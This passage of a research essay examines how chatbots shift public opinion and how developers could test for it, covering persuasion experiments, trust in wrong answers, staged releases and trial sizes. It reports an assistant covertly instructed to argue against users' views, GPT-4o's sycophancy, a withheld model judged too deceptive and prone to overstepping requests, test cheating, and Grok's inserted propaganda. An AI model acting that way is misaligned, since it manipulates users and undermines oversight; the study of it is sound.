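Feelings about political opponents seem to recover faster. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarization as the difference in warmth towards the two parties, which averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with talking to an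 ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced it by 5.3 points more. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points more than the same baseline, but mainly because participants felt less warm towards their own party. Participants' positions on the issue hardly changed in any group.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them answered the questions again. Almost all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw a wider gap between their own position and their party's. A developer who measured affective polarization only at the end of the conversation could have reported a benefit that was gone by the follow-up.

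The effect also depends on what kind of conversation people have. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, recruited 527 Americans to argue about contested issues, most of them with a chatbot. Affective polarization fell 0.21 SD further when people defended their own view against the chatbot than when they had to argue the opposite view. Taken together, the chatbot formats did not reliably reduce polarization more than writing an essay alone, though only 58 people wrote essays. So a test in which everyone has a friendly debate is weak evidence about the effects of a product that people mostly use for quick questions.

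### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure the conversation took place. Outside an experiment, people may never raise the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters with a field experiment, a randomized study of people using a product in ordinary life.

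1. **Getting used to the assistant.** They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them for four weeks to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.
2. **Assignment.** They then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups. The covert group (1,422 people) got a version with a hidden instruction. The control group (1,106) and the overt group (632) kept the ordinary version.
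3. **Eight weeks of use.** The hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.
4. **The final survey.** All three groups answered three questions about UBI. The overt group then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

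Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. They estimated that in a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation by 21 points.

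They chose UBI because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. American politicians seldom discuss it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. Even so, after five weeks UBI had come up in conversations with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end the share had reached 60%. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

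### Correcting for exposure

It would be natural to blame the small effect on the 40% who never encountered the topic. If that were the whole explanation, a forecaster could scale down the laboratory result:

0.36 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22 SD

This is still about six times the observed effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on only the people whom the argument reached. Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Assuming that the instruction affected views only through that argument, they put the argument's effect on those people at 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the overt effect.

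Forgetting explains part of the gap. The overt group answered right after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect they measured remained after a month. If the same share survives here, the forecast falls from 0.22 to 0.09 SD, which is still two and a half times too high. Velez and colleagues also looked at people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. Among those the argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. People with these recent openings may differ from the rest, since whether they had one depended on the conversations they chose to have.

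The amount of text does not seem to explain the rest. The sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 words in the overt one. But people in the covert group who encountered UBI did so in an average of between three and four conversations, which contained about 200 words on the subject in total. A few very active users may have pulled up that average, but the comparison suggests that several passing remarks have much less effect than one conversation on the subject, even when the number of words is similar. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings also received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

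Velez and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments, which show how much the setting matters.

| What people did | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Used the covert version for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| The same, for people whom the argument reached (estimate) | 0.068 |
| Discussed social media, as a paid task, with an assistant quietly favouring it | 0.168 |
| Had one overt conversation about UBI, after twelve weeks with the ordinary assistant | 0.36 |
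| Had one overt conversation about UBI, as members of an online survey panel | 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2, 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5 |

The social media figure is not strictly comparable because it concerns a different topic and compares the slanted assistant with a balanced one. The last row shows the researchers' own test before the launch, which is the kind of evidence a developer would normally have to rely on. Multiplying the DeepSeek result by 60% gives a forecast of 0.34 SD, ten times the effect they later observed, even though DeepSeek was the assistant's default model.

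### What a forecast from the laboratory would need

A better forecast would require knowing how often the topic comes up in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will not durably change public opinion at scale, because most people will go on consuming little political news. However, at a rate of 5.75%, someone who has ten chatbot conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on these subjects. Political conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

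Old conversations can help predict exposure to a new model. Velez and colleagues replayed users' earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant raised UBI. This predicted which users would hear the argument more often, but the researchers still overestimated total exposure, expecting almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument. They had aimed for an instruction that would make the assistant raise UBI in 25–55% of the replayed conversations, far above the eventual 3.4%. The replayed conversations came from weeks when participants were paid to do set tasks, including researching economic data, which may have made openings to raise UBI look more common than they were.

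A forecaster also needs to measure the influence in the form people will encounter. Researchers could ask people to draft a budget with an assistant that mentions UBI once, instead of assigning them a ten-minute debate about UBI. That would still be a survey experiment, and it might give a figure closer to 0.068 than to 0.36.

Users may also react to being influenced. The covert group rated the assistant as 0.12 SD more biased and as trying 0.13 SD harder to persuade them. They were slightly less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend, though they sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully could lose some of the users it wanted to persuade.

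### What the field experiment leaves open

Because the control group also used a chatbot, the experiment isolates the effect of a hidden instruction and cannot show whether twelve weeks with an ordinary assistant changed anyone's opinions. If the assistant had nudged all three groups towards the same way of thinking, comparing the groups would not have revealed it. The result is therefore much more reassuring about deliberate, covert campaigns by AI companies than about influence that nobody intends.

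Velez and colleagues studied a single issue and paid people to keep talking, which probably produced more exposure than normal use would. But they gave the chatbot only a short instruction, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. They had planned a second survey four weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because they found so little in the first.

The experiment also could not detect opinions spreading from one person to another. The researchers recruited participants by emailing nearly five million voters, so few participants are likely to have known each other. Any friends they influenced were outside the study.

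They also did not report whether opinions became more or less varied. Because the assistant argued against each user's view, the design tended to bring users with opposing views closer together. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it, which implies that the gap between them narrowed by about 0.08 SD. A company that pushed everyone in the same direction could produce the same average movement without narrowing the gap.

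### Following wrong answers

Chatbots can persuade people about politics only when politics comes up, which is rare, but people can defer to a chatbot on any question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of their three experiments, people with no chatbot got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong.

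People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. With a difference of little more than 10 points, they were poor at telling good answers from bad. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

On these numbers, deference could also help individuals while making their errors more alike. If a chatbot were right on only 40% of such puzzles, its users would average 0.4 × 71% + 0.6 × 31% = 47%, slightly better than without it, and a developer who checked average accuracy would record a small improvement. But on the 60% of puzzles that the chatbot got wrong, far fewer people than before would have the right answer to share.

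People with a chatbot also become less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The experiments used a fairly weak model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so following it could not count as relying on a good source. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it.

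In another of the experiments, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When people earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI slightly less often and answered more accurately, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as in the summaries above search results.

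The experiments show what happens when a model gets a question wrong, but not how often people will be misled, because stronger models answered most of the film questions correctly. For public reasoning, the drop in people answering "I don't know" may matter as much as the wrong answers themselves. Someone who admits to knowing nothing about a proposed law can still learn about it from a neighbour, but a person who is confident in a wrong answer may pass the mistake on.

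### Does reliance grow with use?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations with the same assistant about questions in science, logic and probability. The assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the assistant disagreed with them, how often it persuaded them rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong.

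The fifth question was one the participant had felt particularly unsure about, and the assistant always argued against their answer. Even after four errors in a row, it persuaded 61% of people to switch. The researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Without feedback, people did not learn which assistant to trust. They followed the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable tendency to follow the helpful one more. Across the experiments, people started out trusting the assistant and became warier only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. They also followed AI advisers more often (83%) than human ones (65%).

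This makes politics a particularly difficult case. Nobody announces the correct answer to whether a tax would be fair, so deference on political questions probably resembles deference in the experiments without feedback, where participants were never shown errors that could have weakened their trust.

Five conversations in one sitting are hardly long-term use. Over longer periods, people come to think better of their chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, with each session, whether or not it was personalized. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. But participants who trusted it were not reliably more persuaded later (p = 0.38), so rising trust does not prove rising deference. To test whether deference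 grows, researchers would have to include the same kinds of wrong answers in the first week and the tenth.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI just once made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Chatbot use may therefore grow, and a forecast that takes the number of conversations from the previous version's records could be too low.

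### Variety within a group

The persuasion experiments are badly suited to measuring homogenization, even though some have tens of thousands of participants. Researchers decided which side the chatbot would take, so any convergence or divergence partly reflects that choice. Hackenburg and colleagues also spread their participants over 707 issues, and Costello and colleagues let each person pick a conspiracy theory, so there are few answers to compare on any one question.

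The creative-writing research from the first section provides clearer evidence. ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but made the collection less diverse. Both results can be true because researchers measure creativity for each writer and diversity across the whole collection.

The same could happen with political arguments. Suppose 100 people each give two reasons for or against a carbon tax, and together they mention 20 different reasons. With a chatbot's help, each person gives four reasons, but everyone gives the same four. Each answer now contains twice as many reasons, while the number of different reasons across the group has fallen from 20 to four. A teacher grading the answers one at a time would see the improvement but not the loss of variety.

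To test for this before release, researchers could give everyone the same policy question and randomly assign each person the new model, the old model or no AI. They would then measure the variety of arguments in each group, using entropy or the effective number of claims from the earlier sections. This gives only one number per group, so estimating its uncertainty requires either many small groups or recalculating the number on repeated random samples of the participants.

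A single session would measure the variety in what people write with AI, but not in what they believe. Someone may paste in a chatbot's reasons and forget them by the evening. Asking the same people to explain their views two weeks later, without AI, would show how many of the shared reasons they still gave.

### A month with ChatGPT

A month-long trial of chatbot use could serve as a model for this kind of test. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. They collected more than 300,000 messages and measured loneliness, time spent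 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

A March 2025 version of the paper reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. Fang and colleagues' revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The early adjustment may help explain the change, because people in the voice groups spent longer talking to the chatbot, and adjusting for something the treatment has altered can distort a randomized comparison. A developer close to launch would be tempted to choose whichever analysis gave the more convenient answer, which is a good reason to specify the analysis before the trial begins.

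Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. People who were getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The same problem would arise in a study of opinions if heavy users thought more alike.

Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the average changes over the month could have come from the season or the holidays. In a trial described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The no-AI group only shows what happens without the researchers' AI, unless its members also stop using their own chatbots.

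To adapt these designs to public reasoning, researchers could give half the participants the new version of a chatbot and half the old one, without telling them which. Instead of asking about loneliness, the surveys would ask participants to answer a fixed set of policy questions, rate both parties and write down their reasons. The chatbot would also have to get a few factual questions wrong, so that researchers could measure how much participants defer to it at the beginning and the end.

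The amount of use would still be modest. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than they had agreed to, or about two and a half hours over the month. With nine groups of about 109 people each, the trial was far too small to detect an effect like the 0.034 SD in the field experiment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that participants drop out of long trials, which typically last only weeks. Even four weeks of use with a check a month later would require a developer to finish the new model at least two months before its release.

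## Staged releases and what they can detect

A staged release, in which some people or places get a new version before others, can show how that version affects users who aren't paid to take part and who choose their own topics. But it needs a comparison group. If a company starts with its most eager customers, it learns how they behave but not what they would have believed if they had kept the old version.

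### Four designs

The main difficulty is interference, which occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose using a new chatbot moves someone's opinion by 0.03 SD, and having friends and colleagues who use it moves that opinion by up to another 0.06 SD, in proportion to the share who use it. If everyone uses the chatbot, opinion moves by 0.09 SD, which is the figure a trial should predict.

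The simplest design randomly assigns individual users to the new version or to a holdout group that stays on the old one. With half the users in each group, people on the new version move by 0.06 SD, half of it through their contacts. The holdouts move by 0.03 SD, all of it through their contacts. The difference between the groups is 0.03 SD, a third of the true effect. Changing the size of the holdout group doesn't change this difference, because both groups have much the same contacts. Meta's 2020 election experiments, covered in a later section, also randomized individual users. The design requires little more than running two versions side by side on randomly chosen users, which companies already do in A/B tests.

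Releasing by town, school or region keeps most of a person's contacts on the same version. If 80% of people's contacts live in their own town and half the towns get the chatbot, opinion moves by 0.084 SD in those towns and by 0.006 SD in the others. The difference, 0.078 SD, is close to the true effect. This accuracy costs the company more, because it must turn away customers based on where they live, while its rivals do not, and stop those customers from getting around the restriction. It also has to choose the towns by lottery, because otherwise it would probably start where demand is strongest, and people there may already differ from everyone else.

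Combining these two designs can measure how effects spread between people. The company gives the new version to 90% of users in some towns and 10% in others, then compares only the users who still have the old version. If those in the 90% towns think differently from those in the 10% towns, they must have picked it up from the people around them.

In a stepped release, every area eventually gets the new version, at a time chosen by lottery. The areas still waiting serve as the comparison. This handles interference as well as a regional release does, and it is easier to defend to customers because nobody misses out permanently. However, the company can't speed up the release when a rival launches something. The comparison also ends when the last area joins. If the first area starts in January and the last in March, the trial cannot detect an effect that takes six months to appear.

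Random encouragement leaves the product available to everyone. The company might offer a free subscription to randomly chosen people, then compare everyone who got the offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't. If the offer raises use from 30% to 50%, the difference between the groups is only a fifth of the effect on the people it persuaded to start. Dividing by 0.2 recovers that effect, provided the offer influences opinions only by getting people to use the chatbot. Like user-level assignment, offers to scattered individuals miss effects that spread between people, though a company could make the offer to whole towns. Subscriptions are cheap for the company to give away, but detecting an effect diluted to a fifth of its size takes 25 times as many people.

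### How many people and how many towns

The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest effect it should detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of d = 0.034. For an effect of that size, n is about 13,600 people per group. Halving the effect would quadruple n.

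Asking people's opinions before the trial as well as after it can greatly reduce the number of people needed. With 2,566 people, comparing only final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.018, presumably because they accounted for earlier answers. At that precision, about 2,800 people per group would be enough. Their experiment was smaller, so the usual two-sided test would have missed a true effect of 0.034 SD slightly more than half the time.

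Randomizing whole communities takes far more people, because neighbours resemble one another and each extra neighbour adds less information. Statisticians describe the resemblance by the intra-community correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between communities. If researchers survey m people in each community, they must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. The trial then needs roughly 149,000 people per group, in 149 communities. Surveying 10,000 people in each community instead of 1,000 only reduces the number of communities to 137, and surveying even more people can't reduce it below about 136. Under the same assumptions, a trial that gave the new version to 25 US states and kept it from the other 25 couldn't detect an effect smaller than about 0.08 SD, even with millions of respondents.

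The value of ρ is a guess, and the number of communities the trial needs depends heavily on it. If 5% of the variation lies between communities, the trial needs nearly 700 of them per group. Political opinions may well vary that much from place to place. A before-and-after design depends on how much the *changes* vary between places, which is probably less, but a company would need earlier survey data to find out.

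Detecting homogenization takes even more people. In the first section's hypothetical example, ten successive versions each lowered the variance of opinion by 3%. Detecting one of these steps would take about 34,000 people per group with individual randomization, assuming that answers follow a bell curve and that the analysis doesn't use people's earlier answers. A/B tests of ordinary size would probably miss every step.

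None of these numbers is large for a company with more than a billion users. Getting the answers is harder, because usage records show what people typed, not what they believe. If one user in twenty answers a survey, the company has to invite 272,000 people to get 13,600 answers, and those who reply may not be typical.

### Effects that take longer than the trial

Even a large enough trial may end too soon to show the full effect. Suppose each month of use shifts someone's opinion by the same small amount, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives into the next month. After t months, a fraction 1 − rᵗ of the final effect has appeared. The table shows two populations that look identical after two months.

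| Share surviving each month | Effect after two months (SD) | After six months | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 95% | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.35 |

The two-month result could be nearly all of a trivial effect or a tenth of a large one. One-off persuasion seems to fade fairly quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and in the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD after three weeks. Nobody has comparable figures for the habit of asking a chatbot first or for beliefs that people have started to act on, which are the subject of the more worrying theories.

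The covert-persuasion experiment was too imprecise to help much here. Velez and colleagues asked one of their questions every week for eight weeks and found no clear growth. But their weekly estimates had standard errors of about 0.02 SD, while the two populations in the table never differ by more than about 0.007 SD over that period.

Companies do not usually wait six months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about the first year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. A six-month trial of GPT-6 Astra would have ended after the company planned to replace it.

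A long-term holdout group can partly solve the problem of updates whose effects are too small to detect one at a time. The company keeps a small random share of users on an old version for a year or more while everyone else receives several updates, then compares the two groups. The combined effect of ten updates could be large enough to detect. However, the company has to keep an outdated model running, and users in the holdout group may leave for a competitor. The result would also arrive long after the first few updates were released, though still in time for the next one.

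### OpenAI's releases, from GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, the best-known early staged release, had no comparison group. In February OpenAI announced the language model, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. The staging gave people time to look for abuse, but because each version became available to everyone at the same time, it could not reveal an effect on public opinion.

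OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in a randomized trial before launch, and the results favoured releasing it, which was the wrong decision. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

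OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

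OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. The trial failed because people tend to like agreement, so a more sycophantic model can score better on all of these measures. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the mistake. The company might have noticed the problem if it had asked both groups of users a few factual questions after wrong advice, or compared the model's answers to users with opposite views.

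Three days of wide release revealed sycophancy that the tests had missed, but sycophancy is easy to see in a single reply, and users could complain about it. They could not have seen their opinions converging, so this case does not show that wide release is a good way to detect such effects.

OpenAI has since developed a better test of a model's behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half.

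Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change. One kind of cheating, which the researchers call calculator hacking, was 21 times as common as predicted. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

Such a test could measure a model's sycophancy or the variety of its arguments before anyone uses it, on topics that people actually raise. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, also gave useful though weaker predictions, so outsiders could run a version of the test. The test can't measure changes in belief, because the users' messages come from old conversations and can't change in response to the new replies. A staged release would have to measure how people respond.

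In September 2026 OpenAI went further and cancelled a release. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave as reasons that the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

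After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and the cancellation suggests the promise was sincere. This matters for testing aggregate effects, because a test is pointless if no result would stop the release. But deception and overreach can be seen in one model's transcripts, without any users. Nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI would have caught a model that was honest and kept to its task but made its users' opinions more alike.

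OpenAI still stages its releases. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and was due to reach paying subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. This is sensible if the danger is that someone will use the model to break into computers, but it doesn't help measure public opinion, because OpenAI selected the organizations that went first and the public had to wait only a few days.

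### A chatbot that changed after its release

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics, including baseball and sinus treatments (Velez et al.). xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

No trial of Grok before its release could have predicted this, because the instruction did not exist yet. A company can change a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o episode to reduce the harm. A trial's result therefore applies only to the combination of model and instructions tested.

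A model's behaviour can also change between launches. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that rates often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt and shifts in what people asked about may explain some of this variation. A company that compared opinions before and after a launch could easily mistake such a fluctuation for the effect of the new model. Comparing users with a holdout group over the same weeks avoids that mistake, provided the company makes any incidental changes to both versions.

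Grok's claims were so out of place that people noticed them quickly. A slant that appeared only in relevant conversations would be harder to spot. Repeating the inexpensive tests of model output on the live product every day would catch many such changes and show when the results of an earlier trial no longer applied.

### Facebook's spread across US colleges

Many uneven rollouts were not planned as trials, but researchers have analysed some of them afterwards. The most instructive is Facebook's, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread college by college. Only people with an email address from a participating college could join until the site opened to the general public in September 2006.

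Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27%.

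The survey didn't ask whether students used Facebook, which is useful here because the estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to give up social media can't measure that wider effect. The effect also seemed to grow with the length of exposure, which a trial of a few weeks would have missed.

The weakness is that Facebook chose the order. It began with elite universities, whose students already had worse mental health than students at the colleges that came later. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap, but it assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts this assumption. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), he shows that the gap between the first and last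 groups of colleges before Facebook arrived was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant, and it also loses significance without the last group. The result therefore depends heavily on comparing places like Harvard with community colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had the longest exposure and probably included more students at risk, so leaving it out could understate the effect. They also compared students within the same college who had spent different numbers of semesters with Facebook, which avoids comparing Harvard with a community college. Eckles still considers the study much better than most research on the subject and finds such an effect plausible.

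He also passes on a warning from the economist Scott Cunningham that matters for any stepped release. When researchers trace the effect over time, they find nothing significant with the traditional statistical method but do find an effect with newer ones. The traditional method partly relies on comparing colleges just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the effect is still growing at the earlier colleges, the method subtracts some of that growth from the result.

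Choosing the order of colleges by lottery would have addressed most of Eckles's criticism. Facebook was already staggering its launch, partly because it had too few servers, so a lottery might have been fairly easy to run, and a few hundred colleges were enough for a randomized comparison. But Facebook also wanted to seem exclusive and stay ahead of competitors, and a lottery would have interfered with both.

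A chatbot company could copy only part of this today. Facebook's college email requirement kept most outsiders away, and students had few similar services to turn to. Students without access to a new chatbot would use another one. There was a baseline only because the health survey had been running since before Facebook existed, and the results still appeared 18 years after the launch.

### National blocks and partial launches of AI

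Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked users there for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after it.

People began getting round the block almost at once. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that Italian searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day and then subsided over three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of the anonymity network Tor also rose. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier paper on the same ban, concluded that a sharp fall in output was brief because users got round the block. If half the people in a blocked region get through, a trial would measure only half the effect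 and need four times the sample to detect it.

All three papers measured work. A similar study of opinions would have been difficult even without the leaks. Only Italy was blocked, so the effect of any Italian news that month could have been mistaken for an effect of the ban. Taking a chatbot away for a month also does not restore the beliefs people had before they used it.

The closest thing to a test of homogenization comes from an online petition platform that gave users in some countries an AI writing tool. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) measured how similar each country's petitions were to one another each week. Access to the tool raised average similarity by 0.056 from a baseline of 0.240, or 23%.

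This is a large effect, and a company could have detected it during a limited release without surveying anyone. It was also fairly steady from week to week, with no obvious sign of the runaway narrowing that some of the mathematical models predict. But it shows only that the petitions read more alike. Their writers may have wanted as wide a range of things as before and used the tool's phrasing to ask for them.

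### The ethics of withholding and imposing a product

One objection to holdout groups is that their members may miss out on a valuable improvement. If a new version is better at recognizing when a rash needs a doctor, some people on the old one will get worse advice. This objection is weaker before a release than after it, because nobody yet knows whether the new version is better overall. When a company can't serve everyone at once, a lottery is also a fairer way to decide who waits than a list of favoured customers.

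The opposite complaint is that the company exposes people to an untested influence without their consent. Users in OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 got the sycophantic model before anyone else did. Companies generally don't need an ethics board's approval for an A/B test. Academic researchers have to submit their plans to a board, though this may not be much of an obstacle. The boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week experiment in covert persuasion exempt, according to Velez and colleagues.

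Asking users for permission solves only part of the problem, because a trial that measures how opinions spread from users to their friends will affect friends who were never asked. Elections make this worse. A few thousand scattered participants are unlikely to change a result, but giving a new chatbot to half the counties in a closely divided state a month before a vote might, and the company would have chosen to take that risk. It could avoid running trials in the weeks before an election, but public reasoning arguably matters most then.

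A limited release is still deployment for the people who get it, as the first section objected. Although OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, doing so could not reverse any effect on its users' opinions. Those changed opinions may also spread to other people or end up in the training data of later models.

The objection is weaker against small trials. A trial with 13,600 people in each group exposes 13,600 people to the new version, while the GPT-4o update reached a service with 500 million weekly users. Even the trial with 149 communities would expose only about 149,000 people if each community had 1,000. The objection is much stronger against a release to 1% of ChatGPT's users, which is far more people than any of these calculations requires.

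It also matters whether the company is prepared to stop. If it has already announced the date of the general release, the limited release is just the first part of the launch. A company could show that the test is real by publishing a stopping rule in advance. For example, it could commit to postponing the general release if the variance of opinion on 20 policy questions falls by more than 3% compared with the holdout group. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 34,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall that large on any one question.

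## Panel surveys and records of public discussion

To apply a stopping rule like that one, a company must know what people thought before the release. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can provide that baseline. Public discussion, such as Reddit comments, is a cheaper source, and the archives go back well before ChatGPT.

### What a panel adds

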